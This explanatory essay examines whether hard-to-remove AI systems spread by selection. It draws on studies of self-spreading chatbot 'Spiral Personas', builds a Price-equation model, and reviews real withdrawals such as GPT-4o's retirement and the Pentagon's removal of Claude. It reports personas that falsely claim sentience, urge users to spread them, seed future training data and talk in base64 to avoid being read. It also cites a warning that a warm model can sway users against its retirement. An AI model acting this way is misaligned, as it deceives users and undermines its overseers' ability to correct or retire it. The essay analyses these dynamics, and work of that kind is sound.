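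Rainey thinks firms may already provide the conditions for something similar. They vary and compete, but they don't normally reproduce in the evolutionary sense. A firm that encoded its routines, knowledge, training and decision-making in a portable AI system could reproduce, because someone could copy the system into a new setting, bring in new staff and get a descendant firm that resembled its parent. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that produced such descendants most reliably. Rainey expects that these firms would select and keep people who complied with the AI's routines. He compares the position humans might end up in to that of the mitochondrion, a once independent bacterium that now supplies the cell's energy and has lost most of its genome.

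He describes the analysis as speculative and gives no example of a firm that has reproduced this way. The process would favour whatever makes firms multiply, which need not include having AI systems that are hard to remove. A hard-to-remove system that slightly harmed its firm could still spread if the firm succeeded, much as a mildly harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. A system that did serious harm would hold back the firm and therefore its own spread.

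### Personas that users spread as text

In 2025 some chatbot users began spreading AI characters by several of these routes at once. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez read hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She described chatbot "personas" that talked about their own awareness and encouraged their users to help awaken others, and named them Spiral Personas after the symbol they used most. Lopez found almost none before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April. She traced nearly all to ChatGPT, probably running GPT-4o.

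Users posted two main kinds of text. "Seeds" were short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Users and their personas designed and tested them together, and when Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, about half worked. "Spores" were files that defined a particular persona so that its user could restore it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Most people kept their spores private, but some shared them widely. Users also posted long manifestos, many of which were explicitly meant to end up in the training data of future models.

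Lopez collected her cases by hand from public posts, so they can't show how common the personas were. One reader disputed the word "parasitic", arguing that users may have posted these texts because they believed a sentient being needed help, which would make them misguided altruists.

A spore does carry over the built-up difficulty of removal, since it contains the character its user has become attached to. But that difficulty applies to the persona, not the AI system. The file makes the system easier to replace because the user can move the character to another one, as the companion user did who took one character through four services.

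*Persona Parasitology* (Raymond Douglas, 2026) applies the biology of parasites to AI personas. It treats the replicator as a pattern of information and the persona as more like a symptom of that pattern. A sincerely kind persona could therefore belong to a pattern that spreads at its users' expense. How much harm a pattern can do and still spread depends on how it is transmitted. One that relies on a long private relationship needs a user who can function and keeps coming back, and Douglas worries about personas that win as much devotion as possible without quite wrecking the user's social life. Selection of that kind would favour personas that are hard to give up. A pattern that spreads through training data needs its user only to upload the text, so it can do more damage.

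### Selected or redesigned

Some readers doubted that selection explains much of this. One commenter on Douglas's post argued that parasites rely on selection because they have no better way to adapt, whereas an AI that can predict its readers' reactions can improve its message directly. Lopez's account of people designing and testing seeds is consistent with that objection. Another commenter attributed the behaviour to training, in which a model rewarded for engagement or upvotes learns to produce vaguely spiritual text for people who enjoy it. On this view, the seeds and spores have little effect, and people in different places get similar personas because they are talking to the same model.

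There is some evidence for this last claim. Lopez reports that users were upset to find what they thought were their own insights in other people's posts, which suggests that the themes had arisen separately. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and such messages were much more common in longer conversations. If a long conversation is enough to produce these claims, users don't need to paste in a seed, though the claims could equally have kept the conversations going. Douglas allows for spontaneous cases by comparing the patterns to prions, misfolded proteins that can arise on their own and then convert others.

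According to a reply in the same discussion, selection and design work together. People developed food preparation tricks without knowing why they worked, and one AI reasoning about how to spread an idea would explore fewer options than many people and chatbots varying it half at random. Papadopoulos and colleagues combined selection and design in their breeding procedure, in which a language model rewrote the texts and the researchers kept those that spread best. Many texts that did well in tests of two meetings lost their message in longer chains, which the designer had not foreseen.

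Whether a rewritten text stays hard to remove depends largely on the rewriter's goal. Someone editing a prompt for reuse can leave out whatever made the original hard to remove, so the trait is not inherited. A person who wants users to stay can instead strengthen the trait, which then spreads because that person intended it to.

### Douglas's predictions in October 2026

Douglas predicted that by late 2026 the personas would divide into strains according to how they spread, with some suited to long relationships and others to Reddit or Discord. If they still looked uniform by then, that would be evidence against strong selection. If single personas used several ways of spreading, that would count against the comparison with parasites. There doesn't appear to be a published count of strains, but Lopez's cases showed mixing, since the projects that users took on with their personas often combined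 seeds, spores and manifestos. The phenomenon also seems to have shrunk. Lopez saw it cool noticeably from August 2025, and a commenter on Douglas's post thought that the loss of GPT-4o had ended new cases at scale. The prediction has not come true, but it has hardly had a fair test, because Douglas had warned that a small population would go through too few generations for strains to separate.

Douglas also predicted that features which help a pattern survive copying, such as seeking continuity and arguing for AI rights, would become standard, while spirals and alchemical symbols would drift. The laboratory chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues ran give this mixed support. In one of them the invitation to pass something on outlasted the original message, as Douglas would expect, but the argument for AI rights disappeared. The decoration was also more stable than he predicted. Words such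 as "resonance", "mirrors" and "echoes" kept appearing in texts selected for unrelated ideas, though he had allowed that such markers might help with spreading.

Another prediction was that if developers suppressed the personas, subtler ones would replace them within months. Lopez had seen early attempts to hide, including a conversation between two personas in base64, an encoding that people can't read at a glance. No clear case of more evasive personas seems to have appeared after GPT-4o was withdrawn. In laboratory tests, newer and more capable models tended to resist the texts better, with exceptions. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the threat real but currently limited.

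Douglas was least sure of his last prediction, that harm would split into quiet cases and dramatic ones with few in between. Nobody can check it from the available cases, because the quiet ones go unreported and the 19 people in the chat-log study took part because they had come to harm. One reason he gave for why he might be wrong is that suppliers replace models within months, so many of these lineages may die out.

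## How far selection can spread the trait

Rapid model replacement, which Douglas mentioned, should limit any trait that spreads because hosts keep the systems that have it. How rapid replacement must be depends on how much longer hosts keep hard-to-remove systems than easy-to-remove ones, and on where they get the replacements. A small mathematical model with invented numbers is enough to work this out.

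A simple model has 100 jobs, each done by one AI system. Some of the systems are hard to remove and the rest are easy to remove, but both kinds do their jobs equally well. Every year, hosts remove 10% of the hard-to-remove systems and 30% of the easy ones, so a hard-to-remove system lasts ten years on average and an easy one a little over three. The model is only an illustration. Nobody seems to have measured real removal rates for the two kinds, and other rates would change most of the figures below. The model tracks averages, so it allows fractions of a system.

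### Survival without copying

Suppose half the systems are hard to remove at the start, and hosts leave every vacancy empty. After one year, 45 hard-to-remove systems and 35 easy ones remain, so the hard-to-remove share has risen to 56%. After five years, about 38 systems remain, and 78% of them are hard to remove. After twenty years, six remain, probably all hard to remove.

Hard-to-remove systems make up a growing share of the systems still deployed, even as their number falls from 50 to 30 and then to six. Whether the trait is spreading or dying out therefore depends on whether one measures its share or its number.

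The geneticist George Price (1995) called this subset selection in *The Nature of Selection*, which he wrote around 1971 and which appeared twenty years after his death. His example was picking the good apples out of a batch. In Darwinian selection, by contrast, the offspring are new individuals. Price wanted one definition for both, so he proposed that selection occurs whenever the amount of each thing that carries over from one set to a corresponding later set depends non-randomly on some property of those things. He deliberately left preferences and decisions out of the definition, so that it covers the rise and fall of firms and products as well as genes. On this definition, a budget review that drops mostly easy-to-remove systems is selection for removal cost, even if nobody mentioned removal cost.

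Subset selection only removes existing variants, so each round leaves less variety for the next, until the process stops. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) gives the example of bankruptcies, which can change the make-up of an industry within days but create no new kind of firm. What the paper calls generative selection, in which survivors replicate imperfectly, can go on indefinitely. Neither kind has to improve anything, since a wolverine that killed the fastest reindeer would be selecting just as much as one that killed the slowest.

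Biologists and philosophers have long argued over whether survival alone deserves to be called natural selection, mostly because of the Gaia hypothesis. James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed in this hypothesis that life regulates conditions on Earth in ways that keep the planet habitable. Critics replied that there is only one Earth and it has no offspring, so natural selection can't have produced such regulation. W. Ford Doolittle, a biologist and one of those critics in the 1980s, later became more sympathetic and argued that selection doesn't need reproduction. In a population of things that neither reproduce nor compete, those that acquire changes that help them last will make up a growing share of the survivors.

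The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept Doolittle's reasoning as long as there is a population of things that vary, but they add that without reproduction, selection explains only why a trait persists or becomes more common, not how it arose. They also reject applying the reasoning to a single Earth, because with one entity nobody can tell whether it lasted because of a helpful trait or by luck, just as one toss that lands heads can't show whether a coin is biased. Likewise, an insurer that has run a single AI system for ten years can't tell whether the system lasted because of a helpful trait or by luck.

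In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), Arthur compares survival alone to pouring beads through a stack of ever finer sieves. Only the smallest beads reach the bottom, but the last sieve alone would have given the same result. He contrasts this with a combination lock with 23 letter wheels. Somebody who spun all the wheels once a second would need about 10^25 years to hit a given phrase, but only about ten minutes if they could leave each correct letter in place. This kind of accumulation requires that the lock's state varies at random, that some states last longer than others, and that changes don't come so fast that they wipe out earlier gains. It doesn't require a population or reproduction, since there is only one lock.

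Much depends on whether the survivors change. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, call selection by survival "(almost) a tautological observation" when they don't change, and a real explanation when they do. They think it doesn't matter whether the process is called Darwinian. Boyle et al. (2025) argue that selection for persistence is a coherent idea even among cycles of life and environment that don't replicate, but concede that natural selection among the organisms inside such a cycle will often favour traits that eventually destabilise it. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* accepts that this filtering occurs but objects that differential survival alone doesn't explain any tendency to acquire persistence.

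AI systems change while they are in use, so a single system can become harder to remove even if nobody copies it. Suppose an insurer adds ten connections a year to its claims system, one of which is hard to undo, and each year it undoes 30% of the easy connections and 10% of the hard ones. The system gradually approaches 30 easy connections and ten hard ones. Hard connections then make up a quarter of the total, although they are only a tenth of those added each year.

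### Filling vacancies from new offers

In practice, hosts don't leave most jobs undone. Suppose they fill every vacancy with a system newly on the market, and a share p of those new offers is hard to remove. If x is the hard-to-remove share of the systems in use, hosts remove 0.1x of the total as hard-to-remove systems and 0.3(1 − x) as easy ones, and a share p of the replacements is hard to remove. The mix stops changing when as many hard-to-remove systems arrive as leave:

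x = 0.3p / (0.1(1 − p) + 0.3p)

When 10% of replacements are hard to remove (p = 10%), the hard-to-remove share of deployed systems, x, settles at 25%. Out of 100 systems, hosts then remove 2.5 of the 25 hard-to-remove ones and 22.5 of the 75 easy ones each year. Since 2.5 of the 25 replacements are also hard to remove, x stays at 25%.

Hard-to-remove systems stay in use three times as long as easy ones, so the ratio of hard to easy among systems in use is three times the ratio among new offers. If a quarter of new offers are hard to remove, half the systems in use are too. If 1% of new offers are hard to remove, about 3% of systems in use are. If a tenth of new offers are hard to remove, hosts would have to keep them more than nine times as long as easy ones for them to become the majority of systems in use.

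Selection occurs here, but its effects can't accumulate, because the systems that last don't influence which systems come onto the market next. The suppliers' choice of p limits how common the trait can become, and if they keep p low, most systems in use will be easy to remove.

### Filling vacancies by copying

Now suppose hosts fill each vacancy with a copy of some system that was in use at the start of the year, and pay no attention to its kind. Of 100 systems, ten are hard to remove. Hosts remove one of these and 27 easy ones, which leaves 28 vacancies. A tenth of the copies that fill them, 2.8, are hard to remove, so the year ends with 10 − 1 + 2.8 = 11.8 hard-to-remove systems. In general the hard-to-remove share grows by

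0.2x(1 − x)

a year, where 0.2 is the gap between the two removal rates. Arthur gives the same expression for small beaks spreading through a population of finches, with a weak fitness advantage in place of the 0.2.

Growth is slow at first, when there are few hard-to-remove systems to copy, and again near the end, when few easily removed ones are left to displace. It is fastest when hard-to-remove systems make up 50% of the total, and their share then rises by five percentage points a year. In the table, both kinds of refilling start from a 10% share, and a tenth of new offers are hard to remove.

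| Years | Vacancies filled from new offers | Vacancies filled by copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 17% | 22% |
| 10 | 21% | 43% |
| 15 | 23% | 67% |
| 20 | 24% | 85% |
| 30 | 25% | 98% |

With copying, the share of hard-to-remove systems passes 50% in the twelfth year and keeps rising towards 100%. If hosts copied only systems that had lasted to the end of the year, it would pass 50% in the ninth. Hosts copy both kinds of system at the same rate, so copying gives hard-to-remove systems no further advantage, but it carries each year's gain into the next year's supply.

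The difference between new offers and copying is starker when the gap in removal rates is much smaller. If hosts removed 10% of the hard-to-remove systems and 11% of the easy ones a year, new offers with a p of 10% would hold the hard-to-remove share at about 11%. Copying would still take it towards 100%, although the rise from 10% to 50% would take about 220 years.

Hosts presumably do some of each. With a p of 10% again, the long-run share depends on how many vacancies they fill by copying:

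| Vacancies filled by copying | Long-run hard-to-remove share |
|---|---|
| none | 25% |
| a quarter | 38% |
| half | 64% |
| three quarters | 86% |
| all | 100% |

Extending a system has the same effect on the count as copying it. If the insurer drops its underwriting system and gives the work to the claims system, a hard-to-remove system does one more job. Bourrat similarly argues in *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia* (2023) that, in biology, things that persist without reproducing can evolve complex structures, provided they grow into the space left by those that disappear.

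Hendrycks stresses that the speed of evolution depends on the number of generations, not years, and he expects AI generations to become very short. If hosts made the same decisions monthly, hard-to-remove systems would pass 50% in the twelfth month. But faster generations would also speed up the forces that oppose the trait, so its eventual share would be the same if everything sped up equally.

Chance can eliminate the trait while it is rare. A single hard-to-remove system among 99 easy-to-remove ones has roughly a 30% chance of leaving no lasting line of copies, even though the odds favour it every year. With ten such systems at the start, the chance that all ten lines fail is tiny.

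### Resets

The model has so far assumed that hard-to-remove systems and their successors always stay hard to remove. A reset is an event, such as a migration, after which a system or its successor is no longer hard to remove. Suppose resets turn a share m of next year's hard-to-remove systems into easy ones. If m is 5%, the trait still spreads from a low level, but it stops at about 74% of systems. If m is 10%, it stops at 44%. If m is one sixth or more, the trait disappears.

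The one-sixth limit comes from the growth rate. While hard-to-remove systems are rare, copying increases their number by almost 20% a year, so 100 would become about 120. Resetting a sixth of those brings the number back to 100. Arthur calls the corresponding limit in his lock model the error threshold. Above it, the lock loses correct letters so fast that the search is no better than random spinning.

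Copying can also act as a reset. Suppose half the copies of hard-to-remove systems start out easy to remove and remain so, while the originals stay hard to remove. The trait then settles at 50%. If more than two thirds of the copies start out easy to remove, it disappears. It would also disappear if hosts avoided hard-to-remove systems, copying them less than a third as often as easy ones.

### The Price equation

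Price found a general way to separate the effect of keeping and copying from the effect of changes such as resets. In the form that suits this model, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Each system has a value z, which is 1 if the system is hard to remove and 0 if it is easy. The average, z̄, is then the share of systems that are hard to remove, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over a year. A system's fitness, w, is the number of its descendants next year, counting itself if it survives, divided by the average number for all systems. *The Price equation program* (2018) uses the same 0-or-1 scoring to track the frequency of one type in a population.

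The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of w and z. It is positive when systems with the trait leave more descendants than systems without it. The transmission term, E(wΔz), is the average change in z between a system and its descendants, weighted by each system's number of descendants. In the model, it measures the effect of resets.

Take x = 10% and m = 5%. Each hard-to-remove system has a 90% chance of surviving and on average produces 0.28 copies, so its w is 1.18. For an easy system w is 0.7 + 0.28 = 0.98. The average over all systems is exactly 1, because hosts fill every job. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages:

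Cov(w, z) = 0.1 × 1.18 − 1 × 0.1 = +0.018

E(wΔz) = 0.1 × 1.18 × (−0.05) = −0.0059

Selection adds 1.8 percentage points and resets remove 0.59, so the share rises from 10% to 11.21%. At the long-run share of 74%, selection adds about 3.9 points and resets remove the same amount, so the share stays constant. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this kind of balance between improvement by selection and decay during transmission, which often push a trait in opposite directions.

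The division between the terms is partly a matter of convention. E(wΔz) includes fitness, so part of what looks like faulty copying arises because hard-to-remove systems leave more descendants to reset. Bourrat prefers a version that multiplies the selection effect by heritability and leaves fitness out of the transmission term. Heritability in the model is 0.95, because 95% of the descendants of hard-to-remove systems are hard to remove and none of the descendants of easy-to-remove ones are. His version gives a selection effect of +1.71 points and a transmission term of −0.50 points, with the same total. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) describes advantages and drawbacks of both forms. It notes that very sick individuals might pass on a trait badly if they reproduced, but since they don't, they have no effect on the standard transmission term. Likewise, a system that hosts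 always scrap before anybody copies it would contribute nothing to that term, however badly copying would have preserved its removal cost.

The equation is true of any population by definition, and Bourrat notes that it has no empirical content of its own. A positive selection term therefore doesn't show that removal cost caused anything. Price's example is a prospector who picks samples for the gold he can see and so also collects silver that he can't see. Hosts that keep AI systems for their quality would likewise end up with higher removal costs if the best systems were also the most deeply connected. A positive term also doesn't show that anyone is copying. In the first year of the model without refilling, the selection term is +6.25 points, more than copying produces in any year, although the systems are disappearing.

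The transmission term can also be positive, because systems become harder to remove as people use them. Suppose every new offer is easy to remove, nobody copies anything, and each year 5% of the surviving easy systems become hard to remove. About 26% of the systems in use will end up hard to remove. Hermida and Okasha illustrate the difference between this change and selection with a class of musical schoolchildren. An entrance exam explains why the class contains musical children rather than others, while years of lessons explain why each child is musical. Hosts that mostly remove easy systems act like the exam, and use that makes a system harder to remove acts like the lessons.

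Bourrat shows that what counts as a change within one thing at a higher level of description can count as selection among its parts at a lower level. The insurer's claims system gathered hard-to-undo connections over the years. Viewed as a whole, the system simply changed, but that change came from selection among its connections.

### Hosts that lose ground

A host that keeps an outdated system may lose business to rivals with better ones. Suppose hosts of hard-to-remove systems lose a fraction c of the jobs those systems do each year, and that the jobs pass to all systems in use in proportion to their numbers. The losses act like extra removals, so the 10% removal rate becomes 10% + c, and the share x of hard-to-remove systems grows by (0.2 − c)x(1 − x) a year. With a c of 10%, their share first passes 50% in the 23rd year. With a c of 20%, the two kinds leave at the same rate and the trait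 stops spreading, and with a higher c its share falls.

Resets and lost business reinforce each other. The table gives the long-run share when hosts fill every vacancy by copying.

| Resets a year (m) | No business lost | c = 5% | c = 10% | c = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 95% | 93% | 90% | 80% |
| 5% | 74% | 65% | 47% | 0% |
| 10% | 44% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

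A c of 15% slows the trait's spread without stopping it, and an m of 5% alone leaves the trait at 74%, but together they eliminate it. If c is zero or positive, resets of a sixth or more a year eliminate the trait.

The value of c could also be negative. Hendrycks expects companies that hand more of their work to capable AIs to outcompete those that hold back. If the deep integration that makes a system hard to remove also makes its host more productive, hosts of hard-to-remove systems gain jobs. If they gain 10% a year, the share passes 50% in the eighth year.

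### What each side has to assume

A gap in removal rates is enough to make hard-to-remove systems a larger share of those in use than of new offers. Hendrycks's side can conclude that the trait will keep spreading until it dominates only if hosts also fill a large part of their vacancies by copying or extending systems already in use. The copies must usually be hard to remove or become so, and resets and lost business together must stay small compared with the gap.

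Sceptics can accept the gap and still expect the trait to stay limited if one of those conditions fails by a wide enough margin. Suppliers might keep designing new offers that are easy to remove, and hosts might choose those over copies. Migrations might reset systems often enough, or rivals might take enough business from hosts that are stuck. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestication relies mainly on the first possibility, in which people control which systems come next.

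Sceptics can't rely on frequent replacement alone, because it doesn't necessarily stop the trait from spreading. In the model with copying, hosts replace 28 of 100 systems in the first year, and the trait spreads because of those replacements. To stop it, hosts have to bring in systems that don't inherit the old systems' difficulty of removal. People can have reason to worry about hard-to-remove systems even if the trait never reaches 100%. If every replacement comes from new offers and only a tenth of these are hard to remove, a quarter of all jobs still end up with a system that its host can't easily drop.

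## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn

The removal rates in the model, 10% a year for hard-to-remove systems and 30% for easy ones, are invented. Real withdrawals could provide better figures, but organisations rarely announce that they have stopped using an AI system. Four withdrawals from 2025 and 2026 have enough public documentation to reconstruct. OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT, the US Defense Department removed Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, and Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 three days after launching it. Four cases are too few to estimate a removal rate, but they show who makes such decisions and what delays them.

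### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o without notice, along with the menu for choosing a model. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration.

Users began protesting within hours, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o on X. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026), OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within five days. In a later notice, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The need for more time shows that the model was hard to remove, but the preference for its style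 was a judgement of quality, and subscribers who held it would have wanted GPT-4o back even if moving had been effortless.

That notice, dated 29 January 2026, set 13 February as GPT-4o's last day in ChatGPT. The protest resumed and a petition gathered more than 20,000 signatures, but this time OpenAI kept to its date. The final removal came 190 days after the first, extending GPT-4o's time in ChatGPT by about 42%.

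According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept GPT-4o for an extra seven weeks, until 3 April, inside their Custom GPTs (chatbots that customers set up for particular tasks). OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a standing arrangement that lets organisations whose workflows rely on an older model keep using it for a limited period. Organisations are probably the customers most likely to have built procedures around one model, so these extensions are fairly direct evidence that the difficulty of removing a model delays its removal.

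OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o succeeded. According to OpenAI, this was because its newer models now had what people had missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Clubic points out that 0.1% of 800 million users is still 800,000 people. If the percentage counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, it also understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model whatever the user had selected, so people who chose GPT-4o didn't always get it.

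Even so, OpenAI had much less to lose by removing GPT-4o in February than in August. Its own cost was mainly the subscriptions that angry users might cancel, and most people had had time to get used to the newer models after six months with them as the default. The argument about hard-to-remove systems is strongest when the cost of removal grows over time, but for GPT-4o that cost had presumably fallen.

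GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 followed. OpenAI says complaints about GPT-4o shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users pick a "Friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's warmth. OpenAI thus deliberately carried over some of what people liked about GPT-4o. It still removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o, even though GPT-5.1 had these features.

Some versions of GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. On 17 February, OpenAI removed the version that many ChatGPT users preferred. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports complaints that the remaining version lacks the removed version's conversational depth. OpenAI scheduled the oldest version to end on 23 October 2026. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), from the small technology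 site Digital Matters, gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API.

The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going eight months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT, according to QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The report describes a supporter's proposal, published on 7 October, that OpenAI release the weights of retired models, without the training data or methods, so that others could run them. If OpenAI agreed, it could no longer withdraw GPT-4o, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power could keep running it.

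### What the #keep4o posts show

Two studies have examined the protest in detail. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and agreed on ten categories. About 13% of posts described depending on GPT-4o for work, about 27% expressed attachment to it, and 6% did both. One creative professional called the sudden loss a huge blow to business, and other users mourned the model as a friend.

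Few of the posts described moving to another service. Lai attributes this to many users seeing their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. One wrote of a character called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For that user, exporting prompts and memories could not move Rui to another model. The companion user who took one character through four services evidently believed a character could survive such a move. So whether attachment to a character keeps someone on a particular model may depend on what that person believes the character to be.

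Lai also found that the way OpenAI removed the model mattered. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Among the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%, though Lai treats this figure as only suggestive because the group is so small. If part of the anger was about having no say rather than about losing GPT-4o itself, a firm that chose to replace a model it used would provoke less anger, at least among the people who made the decision.

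Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu defined categories and used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts into them. About 40% of the posts clear enough to analyse included a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The right-hand column below applies the distinction between removal cost and quality to Wu's categories. A post could include two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

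| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and an ongoing relationship | 37% | Mostly removal cost |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% | Quality |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | Objection to how OpenAI removed it |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% | Either removal cost or quality |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% | Wider principles |
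| Personal support and shared history | 11% | Mostly removal cost |

Removal cost was thus a common reason but far from the only one. We also can't tell from the posts whether users were right about quality. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares the psychological safety of successive GPT models, treats the protest that GPT-4o's successors were "cold" and "soulless" as grief over a replaced companion rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. It also passes on one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can influence its users to oppose its retirement. This would not require any intention on GPT-4o's part, since people could grow fond of a warm model and defend it.

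Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives or ways of switching. Wu concludes that users doubted whether GPT-4o could be replaced. But people who had happily switched to another model had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o, so the sample would have missed them. The 6,270 accounts are also less than 1% of the 800,000 daily users in Clubic's estimate. Wu has so far tested the reliability of the classification only for the reasons, on 200 posts, where agreement between the models and a human reader was moderate to good.

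The number of posts peaked around the February retirement, which OpenAI did not reverse, so public anger alone doesn't explain why it reversed the August removal. One difference is that OpenAI gave no warning in August. Another is that it had fewer active users to lose in February.

### Claude in the Defense Department

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, both hosted the system and wanted it removed. It had signed its first direct contract with Anthropic in 2025. According to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the dispute began in negotiations to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill autonomously.

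Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates of the dispute from the appeals court's opinion. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the department's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, meaning that its products endangered the security of the department's systems. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that the government had historically used this label only for foreign adversaries, and that the dispute put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk.

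The department's dependence on Claude slowed the removal. When Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk, he also said the company would keep providing its services for up to six months to allow a smooth transition. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September. Most executives in the Zapier survey thought they could switch AI suppliers within four weeks, but the department allowed itself almost 26 weeks. The department is far larger than the firms in such surveys and has stricter security rules, but it presumably also knew more about what its systems were connected to.

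Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures provisionally on 26 March and permanently on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports her finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's exclusion of Anthropic on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the reasoning of the majority in this 2–1 decision. These judges accepted that Anthropic might have good intentions, but thought the department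 could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised.

After that ruling, a department spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic products. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports the statement and puts it eight months after the designation. It isn't clear whether the department met its September deadline, because the spokesperson gave no date for the last use, and press reports after the 25 September ruling still described the removal as under way. The spokesperson named no replacement, so Claude's work may have gone to one rival system, to several, or back to people.

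Claude remains in use elsewhere in the government, since the appeals ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using it. The department also stayed interested in Anthropic's technology for a while. Judge Lin noted that officials kept discussing a possible collaboration on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, during the dispute. Anthropic can still ask the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to reverse the decision.

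The case shows that a determined host can remove a system even when removal takes months. The department made its decision because it wanted control over how it could use the system, not because a better rival had appeared. That makes the case an atypical test of the replacement rule, which compares a rival's advantage with the cost of removal. The department's leaders also didn't have to weigh that control against a budget as a firm would, and there seems to be no public estimate of what the removal cost.

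The order covered every use of Claude in the department, so it eventually removed the deeply connected uses as well as the trivial ones. But the instruction was to remove them "as soon as practical", so the complicated uses could still have lasted longer if offices dropped their simple ones in March and kept the rest until the deadline. A list of when each office stopped would show whether that happened, and would be more useful to the argument than the overall eight-month figure.

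### OpenAI's models in Cursor

Cursor is an AI coding program whose users can choose among models from several companies. OpenAI had supplied some of those models for nearly four years. In June 2026 SpaceX, the parent company of the AI developer xAI, agreed to buy Cursor's owner, and the purchase closed in August. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end the supply contract. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them before. OpenAI proposed 12 November, 76 days after the notice, as the shutoff date. Until then Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it already had but get no new ones.

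OpenAI's decision to withdraw its models from Cursor met very little resistance. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the two companies were talking and played down the loss. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI served 5% of Cursor's customers, while The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* gives the 5% as a share of traffic. Truell had good reason to make the figure sound small, but no one appears to have disputed it.

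Users could switch to other models that were already available. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, and The Free Press Journal expected the tool to rely more on xAI's Grok. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explained that people who wanted to keep using OpenAI's models could enter their own OpenAI API key and pay for usage separately, or install OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as an extension inside Cursor.

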